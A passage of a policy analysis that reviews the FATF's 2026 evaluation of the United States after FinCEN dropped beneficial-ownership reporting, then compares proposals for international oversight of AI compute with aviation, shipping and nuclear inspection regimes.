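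The phrase accurately describes the main body of duties, which has only grown. But the FATF has become noticeably more willing to correct itself on peripheral requirements than it was ten years ago, and critics who ignore this are out of date.

### Whether changing crime explains the growth

The FATF argues that its standards have grown because criminals adapt to each safeguard. This is plainly true of some revisions. The standards could not have covered bitcoin in 1990, because it did not exist. The terrorist-financing rules followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the foreign-fighter amendment followed a wave of recruits to Islamic State. The FATF's handling of virtual assets also suggests that it does not take every opportunity to regulate. It tried guidance first and changed the standard only four years after it had studied the risks.

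Criminals are still changing their methods. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) presents the findings of a coalition of banks, public authorities and campaigners that met in Vilnius in October. It describes criminals who rent fraud kits, laundering services and AI agents, and who move money faster than rules can adapt. Standards that never grew would soon miss much of this activity.

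New crimes explain only about half of the 18 revisions that widened or tightened the standards. Launderers have hidden behind companies and trusts for as long as the FATF has existed, and the ownership rules of 2022 and 2023 mainly followed disappointment with the old ones. In 2019 the FATF's ministers noted that few countries could fully show that their authorities had accurate information on who owned companies. The FATF tightened the standard three years later, but the United States has since withdrawn most of its own ownership reporting. The asset-recovery changes likewise came after countries around the world had confiscated little criminal money. Stricter wording may help in such cases if the old text was too vague to enforce, but countries may also neglect the stricter rules.

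Adaptation by criminals can also be a reason to doubt the rules. If launderers respond to bank checks by moving to crypto exchanges, and to checks on exchanges by moving to decentralised finance, the FATF will always find a new threat to justify the next rule. The rules are still worthwhile if each move makes laundering more expensive or riskier, so that some criminals give up or get caught. Otherwise, the FATF is adding expense for honest customers while the laundering goes on elsewhere. Nazzari and Reuter found no sign that laundering has become harder or more expensive, which weakens the case for the rules.

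Changes in crime and technology should also make some rules obsolete. A control designed for cash or paper records may do little once most customers pay by phone, and better software may make an old reporting duty redundant. If the standards simply followed crime, the FATF would have dropped a few such duties in 36 years, but the amendments since 2012 include no example. Changes in crime can therefore explain why the FATF adds rules but not why it keeps all the old ones. Its 2019 mandate already includes examining the impact of measures against misuse of the financial system, so it has the authority to check whether old rules still work. According to the Vilnius findings, "the preventive effect goes unmeasured", and participants there agreed that the system must show its results.

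## The 2026 evaluation of the United States

In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted almost every American company from a rule for which the FATF had raised the country's grade a year earlier. Assessors visited a year after the exemption. Their report is a good test of whether peer review can restrain a powerful government that wants to remove a rule.

### The rule and its removal

The rule concerned beneficial owners, the people who really own or control a company. A criminal can use a shell company, which does no real business, to hold a bank account or buy a house anonymously. The FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) praised the American system in most respects but found that investigators could not get accurate ownership information in time. It gave the country a low rating for effectiveness on ownership and a non-compliant rating on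 Recommendation 24, which covers companies.

Congress responded to the problem with the Corporate Transparency Act, part of a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021 after Congress overrode President Trump's veto (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026). The act required companies to give their owners' names, birth dates and addresses to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit. The requirement covered about 32 million companies when it took effect in January 2024, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues).

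The FATF raised the US grade on Recommendation 24 to largely compliant in March 2024, less than three months after companies began to report. Its follow-up report announcing the change, *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2024), examined the law but not whether it worked in practice.

Courts blocked the rule several times in late 2024 and early 2025, and on 26 March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim exemption for all domestic companies. Foreign companies registered to do business in the US still had to report, but they no longer had to name American owners. According to Bisanz and colleagues, about 20,000 companies remained covered, fewer than one in a thousand of the original number.

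FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already reported. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this "a victory for common sense and American small businesses". He argued that the rule had burdened millions of law-abiding owners and that ending it would not compromise national security.

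The timing of the exemption suggests that the Treasury was not very worried about its grade. The assessors visited from 9 to 27 March 2026. If the Treasury had waited until April 2026 to issue the exemption, the original rule would still have been in force when the assessors left, and they would have had to count it. In October 2024, under the previous administration, the Treasury had said it was still pursuing reforms before the evaluation.

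### What the assessors found

The plenary adopted the report in October 2026, and FATF (2026) published it on 1 December as a joint evaluation with the regional bodies for the Asia-Pacific and the Caribbean. *FATF US evaluation 2026*, a summary by the offshore finance writer Charles Pycraft (2026), reports high or substantial effectiveness on nine of the 11 Immediate Outcomes and low effectiveness on the other two. The country was compliant or largely compliant on 30 of the 40 Recommendations.

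| | 2016 evaluation | 2024 follow-up | 2026 evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations at compliant or largely compliant | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| Recommendation 24, on company ownership | Non-compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant |
| Outcomes at high or substantial | 8 of 11 | No new grades | 9 of 11 |
| Outcome on ownership transparency | Low | No new grade | Low |

The exemption did the US very little harm in the FATF's system. Its effectiveness grade on ownership was already the lowest possible, and the Corporate Transparency Act had never raised it because follow-up reports don't change effectiveness grades. Its grade on Recommendation 24 fell one step, but even that may not be entirely due to the exemption, because the 2026 assessors applied the stricter standard the FATF adopted in 2022. That grade is still better than in 2016, probably because since 2018 American banks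 have had to ask corporate customers who owns them.

The assessors found that American investigators can identify a company's owners in complex cases. But ownership information is scattered and often arrives late, which makes it hard to look systematically for companies involved in fraud, drug trafficking or sanctions evasion. State registries generally do not collect this information.

The other low grade was for supervision of businesses outside the financial sector. Lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies and trusts still have no comprehensive AML/CFT duties in the US. In 2016 the FATF graded these businesses together with banks, so the fall from that year's moderate grade doesn't show that supervision has got worse. The US was non-compliant on all three Recommendations for these businesses in 2016, and it still was in 2024.

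### Enhanced follow-up and the grey list

The two low outcomes put the US in enhanced follow-up, with three years to complete its roadmap. The US also went into enhanced follow-up after its 2016 evaluation.

Some press accounts made the result sound much worse. *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor* (2026), a story by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, said in its headline that the FATF had put the US under "increased monitoring". That is the official name of the grey list, which does not include the US.

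The US is also not close to the triggers for referral, though another delegation could nominate it. It has ten weak technical grades, five short of the threshold, and only two weak outcomes. In 2024 it was weak on one of the six core Recommendations, the reporting of suspicious transactions.

### Who has to justify a change

The assessors' most important criticism was that the US "did not demonstrate that the substantially narrowed reporting scope remains proportionate" to the risks its companies pose. They compared the 32 million companies originally covered with an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year under the new rule. In their analysis of Recommendation 24, they also objected that the US had given no clear risk-based justification for exempting foreign companies from naming their American owners.

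The US government's own evidence made this a reasonable question. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the exemption in *Corporate Transparency* (2026). It noted that the Treasury's latest risk assessment described shell companies laundering money from drug trafficking, cybercrime and fraud. It recommended that the Treasury work out how to address the gap the exemption had left, but the Treasury disagreed with the recommendation.

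But the FATF had not asked for a similar justification when the US added the rule. In 2024 its analysts considered whether the penalties for failing to report were proportionate, but not whether it was proportionate to require reports from 32 million companies, most of them presumably honest small businesses. They gave little weight to the law's 23 exemptions, mainly because most of the exempt businesses were already regulated, but still counted it as a minor shortcoming that some companies did not have to register. An annex to the same report criticised other American exemptions as "not supported by proven low risk". A government therefore had to show that a business was low-risk before exempting it, but could regulate it without showing that it was high-risk.

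Defenders can answer that a country owes a reason only if it breaks its promise to make ownership information available. But the FATF did not have to weigh the cost when it wrote the standard either.

The FATF sometimes asks governments to justify strict rules. *The Financial Action Task Force*, an article on the national-security law site Just Security, describes two recent examples under Recommendation 8, which covers charities. India got a partially compliant grade in 2024 after assessors raised concerns about burdensome registration and audit requirements. Belgium got the same grade in December 2025 because it had not identified which charities were at risk. The FATF could ask similar questions about a rule that requires millions of companies to report their owners.

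It also left the US some choice of method. The roadmap calls for federal authorities to have quick access to accurate, up-to-date ownership information on domestic companies, which does not necessarily require every company to report to FinCEN again. It is more specific about foreign companies, calling for the US to remove the exemption for American owners.

Nobody has good evidence on whether the original rule was worth its cost. FinCEN received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before the exemption, fewer than half the number of companies covered, and investigators had little time to use them. FinCEN has asked the National Archives for permission to dispose of the reports, which would make it harder to find out how useful they were. Public comments on the request closed on 30 November 2026, and Pycraft found no public decision.

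Despite the exemption, banks must still ask corporate customers who owns them when they open an account. Sanneh (2026), in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, reports that banks had hoped FinCEN's database would help with these checks. Some of the small businesses' savings may therefore come at the banks' expense.

Other countries also lose something, because the act allowed FinCEN to share ownership information with foreign police and prosecutors. Bessent's stated reasons covered American businesses and national security, but not the benefits to other countries. Defenders of the FATF think outside pressure should correct this kind of omission.

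### How each side read the report

The Treasury announced the report's adoption on 6 November, more than three weeks before the FATF published it. According to Pycraft, the announcement's headline said the FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system. This was selective but not false, since the assessors called the system "mature and highly capable" and its nine good outcomes out of 11 (82%) are well above the 43% average for FATF members in evaluations up to 2021.

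Reporters who had the published report gave more attention to its criticisms. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) mentioned both the system's strengths and its gaps, while Appel's *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (2026) led with the weaknesses.

Groups that campaign for financial transparency had expected the low ownership grade. In August, the FACT Coalition warned in *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury's Rule Rolling Back Protections* that the exemption put the 2024 upgrade at risk. The Treasury had argued that foreign criminals were the main danger, but the coalition objected that these criminals often use American companies, which no longer have to report. It also quoted the head of the National District Attorneys Association, who said the change had made it much harder for prosecutors to tell criminals from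 legitimate businesses. The warning did not change the Treasury's position.

A Just Security article published in March 2026, while the assessors were at work, had been more hopeful about the evaluation. It described the FATF as one of the few outside bodies that still had influence over the US, which had announced in January that it would leave 66 international organisations. The article argued that the FATF would be harder to leave because the US had great influence there and wanted to protect the dollar's central role in world finance.

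The article, which was mainly about charities, accused the administration of using counter-terrorism powers against groups it saw as political opponents, and argued that the US deserved the same grade on Recommendation 8 as India and Belgium. It also reported a survey of 20 non-profit organisations and 11 donors and financial institutions, some of which described delays in sending grants or emergency relief abroad. Campaigners were therefore asking the FATF to make the US regulate companies more and charities less.

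### Why the United States had little to fear

In the earlier formula, p, the probability of listing, is close to zero for the US, because it is far from the triggers and other countries would hesitate to list it. L, the loss from a listing, is probably also small relative to the economy. A foreign bank can close its accounts in Vanuatu, but it can hardly do without dollars or the New York banks that handle them. The Treasury could therefore decide almost entirely on the rule's domestic merits as it saw them.

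The journalist Oliver Bullough argues that large countries have always had this advantage. In *Can a Task Force set up to punish the little guy*, he points out that the FATF's first blacklist included Niue and the Marshall Islands for secrecy about shell companies, at a time when even the FBI could not find out who owned a corporation in Nevada. The plenary that adopted the US report also put Vietnam on notice.

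The US helps to enforce the lists against other countries. On 30 October, after the plenary, FinCEN told American financial institutions to consider the FATF's position on listed countries when reviewing their own policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Because the lists are useful to Washington, it has a reason to stay in the FATF even when it dislikes its own grades.

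Bullough had predicted that the US might walk out if the FATF criticised the Trump administration, and that the FATF would lose its credibility if it didn't. The assessors did criticise the exemption plainly, and the Treasury welcomed the report. The FATF has shown that it will give a powerful member a bad grade, but not yet that it can make one act on it.

The previous round gives little reason to expect quick results from the new roadmap. The FATF expected countries to fix most of their technical shortcomings within three years, which for the US meant by October 2019. The US did not get a better grade on company ownership until 2024. By then it had been through seven follow-up reports and was still non-compliant on the three Recommendations covering lawyers, estate agents and similar businesses.

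If the US misses the new deadline, it could try to block any penalty with its own vote in the plenary. Other members would also have to consider what the FATF would lose if its most powerful member left.

American courts may have more effect. On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption, arguing that FinCEN had effectively rewritten an act of Congress. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* explains that they also asked the court to stop FinCEN from deleting the data while the case continues. If they win, domestic companies may have to report again and the US grade could rise, but this would not show that the FATF had forced the change.

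The US also faces international criticism from outside the FATF. In June 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked the US to make accurate ownership information available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026). FinCEN issued its final exemption less than two months later.

### The direction and strength of the pressure

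On company ownership, the FATF clearly pushed the United States towards more regulation. It raised the US grade when the country added a reporting rule and lowered it after FinCEN removed most of that rule. It asked for proof of proportionality only after the removal, and its roadmap would now require more reporting. The Indian and Belgian grades show that the FATF can push for less regulation of charities, but nothing comparable protected American companies from a reporting rule that might not be worth its cost.

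The pressure was also too weak to stop the US from deregulating. FinCEN made the ownership exemption permanent after the assessors left but before the plenary discussed their report, when a government worried about its reputation might have waited. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN also dropped a six-year-old proposal to collect information on smaller cross-border payments. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes proposals by American regulators to focus on "significant or systemic" failures at banks instead of minor technical ones. Those proposals may fit the FATF's risk-based approach, so they are weaker evidence of defiance than the exemption.

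One case can't show how other powerful countries would behave, or even how a different American administration would. The US adopted the Corporate Transparency Act after its bad grade in 2016, although Congress also wanted to help American investigators. But the case limits the critics' claim that the FATF pushes states towards ever more regulation, because the US loosened its rules despite FATF pressure to tighten them.

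The US case is also a problem for defenders of the FATF, because the threat of listing gave the US little reason to close gaps in its rules. The FATF warned in 2016 that the dollar's dominance exposed the US to substantial money-laundering risks, so these gaps can do great harm abroad.

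## Proposals for international compute oversight and the inspection systems they copy

The United States would matter even more to a compute oversight body than it does to the FATF, because it and its allies control the supply of advanced AI chips. Researchers have proposed several such bodies since 2023. Most would offer countries access to chips or markets in return for regulating AI developers, but they differ on whether international reviewers would check governments, cloud companies or data centres.

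### Certifying countries instead of companies

The International AI Organization proposed by Trager and colleagues is the proposal most similar to the FATF. It would cover civilian AI, especially frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). Each country's regulator would license and inspect AI companies. The organisation would check the regulator and certify the country if its laws met international standards and it could reliably enforce them.

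Trager and colleagues sketch what those standards might require. A developer would need a licence to train or release a model that used more than a set amount of compute, for example 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform). It would tell the regulator in advance what data and hardware it planned to use, and either the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The company itself would need a second licence, which would depend on its security and compliance record. Data centres with more than perhaps 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and would have to account for every chip they bought, refuse to serve unlicensed AI companies and report customers who trained frontier models.

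The organisation would probably also test whether a country's system achieved a set of outcomes, as the FATF does with its 11. Choosing the outcomes would be difficult, because a figure such as the number of licences a regulator refuses doesn't show whether anyone is safer.

Unlike the FATF, which borrows its assessors from governments, this organisation would have its own staff. Its governing body might elect them for limited terms, with quotas for each region. The staff could also monitor companies directly for any country that asked. A small state could then join without building a full regulator, which would spare it the kind of burden Mauritius took on with its financial intelligence unit. But the organisation would be certifying that country based partly on its own monitoring, and might be slow to find fault with that monitoring.

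The organisation would write its standards together with national regulators and companies. Trager and colleagues are less certain who should control it. They consider a UN agency, an independent non-profit and a public-private partnership, and suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries. Those countries may understand the risks best but be unwilling to reveal how their models work, so they could recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons for it. Trager and colleagues accept that such a recommendation might persuade fewer governments. Other members would also find it hard to judge whether the standard was worth the burden of complying.

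A country that failed to get a certificate would lose access to markets. Suppose this happened to Arvia, the invented country from earlier sections. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included Arvian AI. A German carmaker that used an Arvian model to design its brakes might then be unable to sell its cars in those countries, so it would have a strong reason to change supplier. Chip-exporting countries could also refuse to supply Arvia's data centres.

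These penalties would be written into national law, while the FATF depends largely on how foreign banks choose to react to a listing. Trager and colleagues add an option that would make the penalties harder to avoid, by requiring a country to adopt the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. Governments often leave it to one another to punish a rule-breaker, because each would rather keep trading. Under this option, a government that wanted to keep trading with Arvia would have to get the rules changed or risk losing its certificate. The arrangement would be fragile, however, because if one large market left, others could stop enforcing the restrictions. Trade in software would also be harder to control than trade in physical goods.

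Little in the design would stop the standards from growing. Trager and colleagues focus on frontier models but say the approach could apply more broadly, to harms from algorithmic bias to threats to public safety. They do describe one limit, used by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment. It forbids countries in its certification scheme from repeating tests, partly so that they can't make the process more onerous. A similar rule would reduce duplicate checks but not the number of requirements.

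### Five other designs

Ho and colleagues outline an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the companies that rent out compute do much of the checking, and suggests a body like the FATF to coordinate governments. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that those companies check their customers as banks do.

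In *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposes peer review of national AI regulators. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the most intrusive design, which is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and would eventually send inspectors into data centres.

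| Proposal | What reviewers would measure | Who would review | What failure would cost | Limits on later expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A country's AI laws and its ability to enforce them | The organisation's staff | Export markets, possibly chips | Focus on frontier models, which members could widen |
| Ho and colleagues | Compliance with international standards | The organisation, perhaps with industry groups | Possibly access to AI, compute or export markets | Advice to concentrate on advanced systems that pose global risks |
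| Heim and colleagues | Oversight of cloud companies | A body like the FATF, with methods still to be worked out | Possibly access to advanced chips | Focus on frontier AI, with several extensions already suggested |
| Egan and Heim | Cloud companies' checks on their largest customers | National regulators, starting with the US | Fines for cloud companies, loss of compute for customers | A compute threshold that governments could raise or lower |
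| SCSP | How national regulators apply common rules | Other members | Lost business and investment | Non-binding rules on three broad kinds of harm |
| Belfield | Whether companies and data centres follow agreed safeguards | An international agency | Access to advanced chips | Only the largest data centres and most advanced chips |

Ho and colleagues rank the ways a governance organisation could monitor countries from least to most intrusive. Countries could report on themselves, the organisation could check their laws and enforcement as the FATF does, or inspectors could visit large data centres. Governments would find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring.

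Ho and colleagues also expect the organisation to have trouble keeping its scope narrow, because a model at the frontier one year may be outdated and widely available the next. Members could stop overseeing older models or track them as they spread. International standards are also slow to write, so the organisation might need help from faster expert bodies.

Cloud companies already know roughly how much compute each customer uses, because they bill for it. Heim and colleagues propose that they use this information to keep records, check whether customers' reports to regulators are accurate and, if a regulator orders it, cut a customer off. The information is good enough for some of this work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested the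 software against customers who disguise their activity.

The international body would share information and help align rules and enforcement. Heim and colleagues, however, see a weakness in the comparison with the FATF. Most governments want to stop organised crime and terrorism, but some may doubt that AI is dangerous and use light rules to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. Countries that build more of their own computing capacity may also lose interest in common rules.

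Heim and colleagues started from a 2023 US executive order that required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. They suggested extending the checks to domestic customers and some smaller projects, and setting further thresholds for how companies use finished models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before most of these changes could happen. The proposals still show how easily a narrow reporting duty could become much broader.

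Egan and Heim would require cloud companies to find out who owns any customer whose compute use passes a threshold, watch for changes in that use, and report high-risk customers to the government. One possible warning sign is that the customer comes from a country on the FATF's black list. A country's weak controls on money laundering could therefore make it harder for its companies to get compute.

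Egan and Heim also draw lessons from the early years of bank reporting in the United States. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and many banks ignored them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive, splitting large transactions to stay below the $10,000 threshold. AI developers might likewise split a training project among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim hoped that the new American rule on company ownership would at least make it harder for developers to hide behind shell companies, but FinCEN has since exempted domestic companies.

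Egan and Heim expect their scheme to be much cheaper than the banks' checks because only a few large companies would meet the threshold. They propose reviewing the threshold regularly. Governments might lower it as developers learned to train dangerous models with less compute, or raise it if society became better at managing the risks. Raising it would be an explicit way to loosen the rules, though society's ability to manage the risks would be much harder to measure than the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

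**Peer review of regulators.** SCSP's forum would start with the G20 countries and add any other country that was home to an AI developer above a compute threshold. Qualifying developers would vote too, but states together would have twice as many votes as developers. Each state's votes would depend on how many qualifying developers it had, with a minimum of one vote. A country with most of the leading developers could therefore have a lot of influence over the standards that other members would later use to review its regulator.

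SCSP expects businesses and investors to avoid a country that fails its review, and cites the effect of grey-listing on foreign investment in Pakistan. The average effect of failing a review might be modest, as the average effect of grey-listing seems to be. AI investors also don't face the fines that make banks cautious.

Belfield proposes an international agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would introduce monitoring in stages. The agency would first compare what AI companies had promised with what they published and what independent testers found. It could then monitor data centres remotely, and later inspect randomly chosen chips to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. It would also promote research and help countries share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy.

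A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that did not follow the safeguards. The threat would be serious because chips go out of date too quickly for a country to rely on a stockpile. Exporters could lift the restriction once the country complied.

Belfield wants to keep the system narrow. The chips it would cover make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, and a register of them could begin with reports from six companies. The compute threshold for extra scrutiny should rise over time so that it covers only a small number of frontier models. But Belfield also expects the safeguards to "evolve incrementally", and thinks that existing rules will create pressure to close loopholes. This expectation conflicts with keeping the system narrow unless someone is responsible for deciding which loopholes are worth closing.

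Belfield considers an agency of US allies more likely at first than one that includes China. An allied agency would be easier to agree on but would leave out one of the two leading AI powers. Countries without access to advanced chips might also see it as unfair, as many have seen the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which treats states with nuclear weapons differently from the rest.

### Aviation and shipping audits

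The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, airports and aircraft. It publishes how far each country complies with its standards and can announce a significant safety concern. ICAO can't ground planes, but other governments can; the US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, assesses countries itself against the ICAO standards and can stop a failing country's airlines from operating in the US. China and the European Union have related policies. A country that wants its airlines to reach the world's largest markets must therefore meet at least some of the standards.

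ICAO and its members also help governments improve. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the US trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses. Kyrgyzstan resolved the safety concern. A compute oversight body could do the same for a government that wanted to comply but lacked engineers.

A government that corrects its failings can get its airlines' access back, but it still has to follow the same rules. ICAO's audits give a country a higher score for meeting more of the requirements, and no extra credit for achieving the same safety with fewer. The FATF's technical grades are similar in this respect.

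Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, a government that finds an aviation standard impracticable can notify ICAO that its own rules differ. Other members can then decide whether the difference matters to them and protect themselves if the rules are too low. China, for instance, recognises foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the ICAO minimum. The FATF also allows exemptions, but a country must show that the risk is low.

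The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, audits governments' control of shipping. It too relies on other countries for enforcement: ports can delay, detain or turn away ships from a country that falls short. Good results can also lead to less inspection. Since 2011, port authorities in Europe and the North Atlantic have inspected low-risk ships every two to three years and high-risk ships about every six months. A ship can qualify as low-risk only if, among other things, its flag state has undergone an IMO audit. The ship must still follow the same safety rules, but its owner loses less time to inspections.

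### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. As Belfield describes, its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and in the early 1970s the agency agreed on a model for the inspections. The treaty also restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries without safeguards, and Belfield's chip agreement copies this part.

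These inspections concentrated on material that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The agency began to consider intelligence from member states, and in 1997 its board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it must report on much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and some research and manufacturing. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples that may reveal undeclared work. The protocol is voluntary, but well over 100 countries have brought it into force.

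The wider powers also made lighter inspection possible. If the agency finds no sign that a country has diverted declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or activities, it can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can then reduce routine inspections at declared sites, because the additional information and access make a secret programme less likely to go unnoticed. Australia became the first country under these "integrated safeguards" in 2001, and Japan followed in 2004. The agency reviews its conclusion every year and can withdraw it.

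Among these models, nuclear safeguards are therefore the best example of a review that leads to less oversight. The reduction is limited, since the country keeps all its legal duties and must first accept more intrusive powers. The agency also had a financial reason to allow it, because it employs the inspectors and saves money when they make fewer visits. The FATF saves nothing when a country drops a rule, because banks and their customers bear most of the cost.

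Critics of an IAEA for AI object that governments do not agree on the danger, that software is harder to inspect than uranium, and that the IAEA has not prevented the spread of nuclear weapons. Belfield replies that tests of AI models will provide better evidence of the risks, that training a frontier model requires huge, visible data centres, and that the IAEA is successful by most assessments. Chips may be easier to control at the source than nuclear goods, because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each nuclear good under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

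The comparison is weaker for setting a limit. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb changes little, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years, partly because hardware gets cheaper. An agency that reduced its checks on smaller data centres might therefore have to restore them a few years later.

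Trager and colleagues raise another problem. IAEA inspectors mainly check countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the agency can refer violations to the UN Security Council, where decisions are highly political. An AI agency would need to inspect the leading powers above all, some of which can veto the Council's decisions.

### What existed in late 2026

Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set the terms for a new organisation, with agreement on its structure within six months. Three years later, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a multilateral framework within a year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). He also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more openness about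 serious incidents.

Participants at the summit discussed compute mainly as something poorer countries needed more of. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that they proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments and companies to invest in AI in the Global South. Those countries may have little interest in an oversight body that offers them only inspections and the threat of losing chips. The body could offer access to the shared pools in return, much as the IAEA helps its members use nuclear energy.

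In 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to establish an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is where governments talk, but neither inspects data centres or certifies countries. The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the speakers. Five days later, the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argued that arms control for AI would fail unless countries could check one another's commitments. In the same month, a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

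China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, favours a system centred on the UN. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the report's two leaders, also worked on the certification proposal with Trager. But the report criticises export controls and "technological blockades", so its supporters might welcome common standards and still reject chip bans as a way to enforce them. The US government has preferred self-regulation. In September 2026 President Trump brought together AI executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

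Newer proposals rely more heavily on technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine chip registers, licences and limits built into the chips. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional safety treaty under which countries would verify one another's compliance. In November 2026, the lawyers Martin and Kelly argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* for limits on developing and releasing frontier AI that independent auditors could check.

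Much of the technology is not ready. The hardware survey cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four to become widespread. Even if chip companies had started in April 2026, when the survey appeared, the controls would not be widespread until between late 2031 and 2034. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a treaty to pause AI training today would probably require shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. A body that graded governments' laws and regulators could start sooner, because it could use records that cloud companies already keep.

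It would also need national rules to grade, and there are still few of them. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The US has revoked the executive order that set its own reporting threshold, and Britain relies on voluntary agreements with developers. When the survey appeared, none of the three had an independent technical way to verify how much compute a company had used.

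Erben and colleagues, whom the survey cites, recommend raising the European threshold tenfold and reviewing it regularly, because many more models will otherwise exceed it as training runs grow. The law allows changes to the threshold but has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

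## Whether a compute oversight body would push in one direction

If the EU leaves its compute threshold where it is, the AI Act's extra duties will cover more models every year, because developers keep training larger ones. Compute rules could therefore expand without anyone voting to extend them, whereas the FATF's standards have mostly grown by amendment. But compute rules might also be easier to limit, because inspectors can count compute.

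### What the body would grade

Chips are easier to assess than a country's success against money laundering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that large training runs need buildings that draw a lot of power, that exporters can refuse to sell advanced chips, and that engineers can count the operations performed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a register in which owners tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and update the record at every sale. Assessors could check the register against electricity use and manufacturers' sales.

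If grades were based on such a register, a country that had accounted for all its chips would have the top grade and couldn't raise it by writing more rules.

The register wouldn't show what the chips were doing, though, and regulators still rely on developers to tell them that. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has counters that record its operations, but according to the hardware survey they were built for debugging and would offer little protection against an owner who wanted to cheat. Until better meters exist, a body assessing whether countries controlled dangerous training would also have to ask about their laws, regulators and inspections. It would then be grading something almost as open-ended as what the FATF calls effectiveness.

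A recent index gives some idea of what such grading might reward. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. It puts each country in a tier from S (the highest) to D on 22 indicators, which are built from 130 yes-or-no questions. Most of the questions are about whether a country has a particular mechanism, such as an AI law, a safety institute or a channel for reporting incidents. No question covers whether anyone has estimated what a rule costs, and countries get no credit for repealing one.

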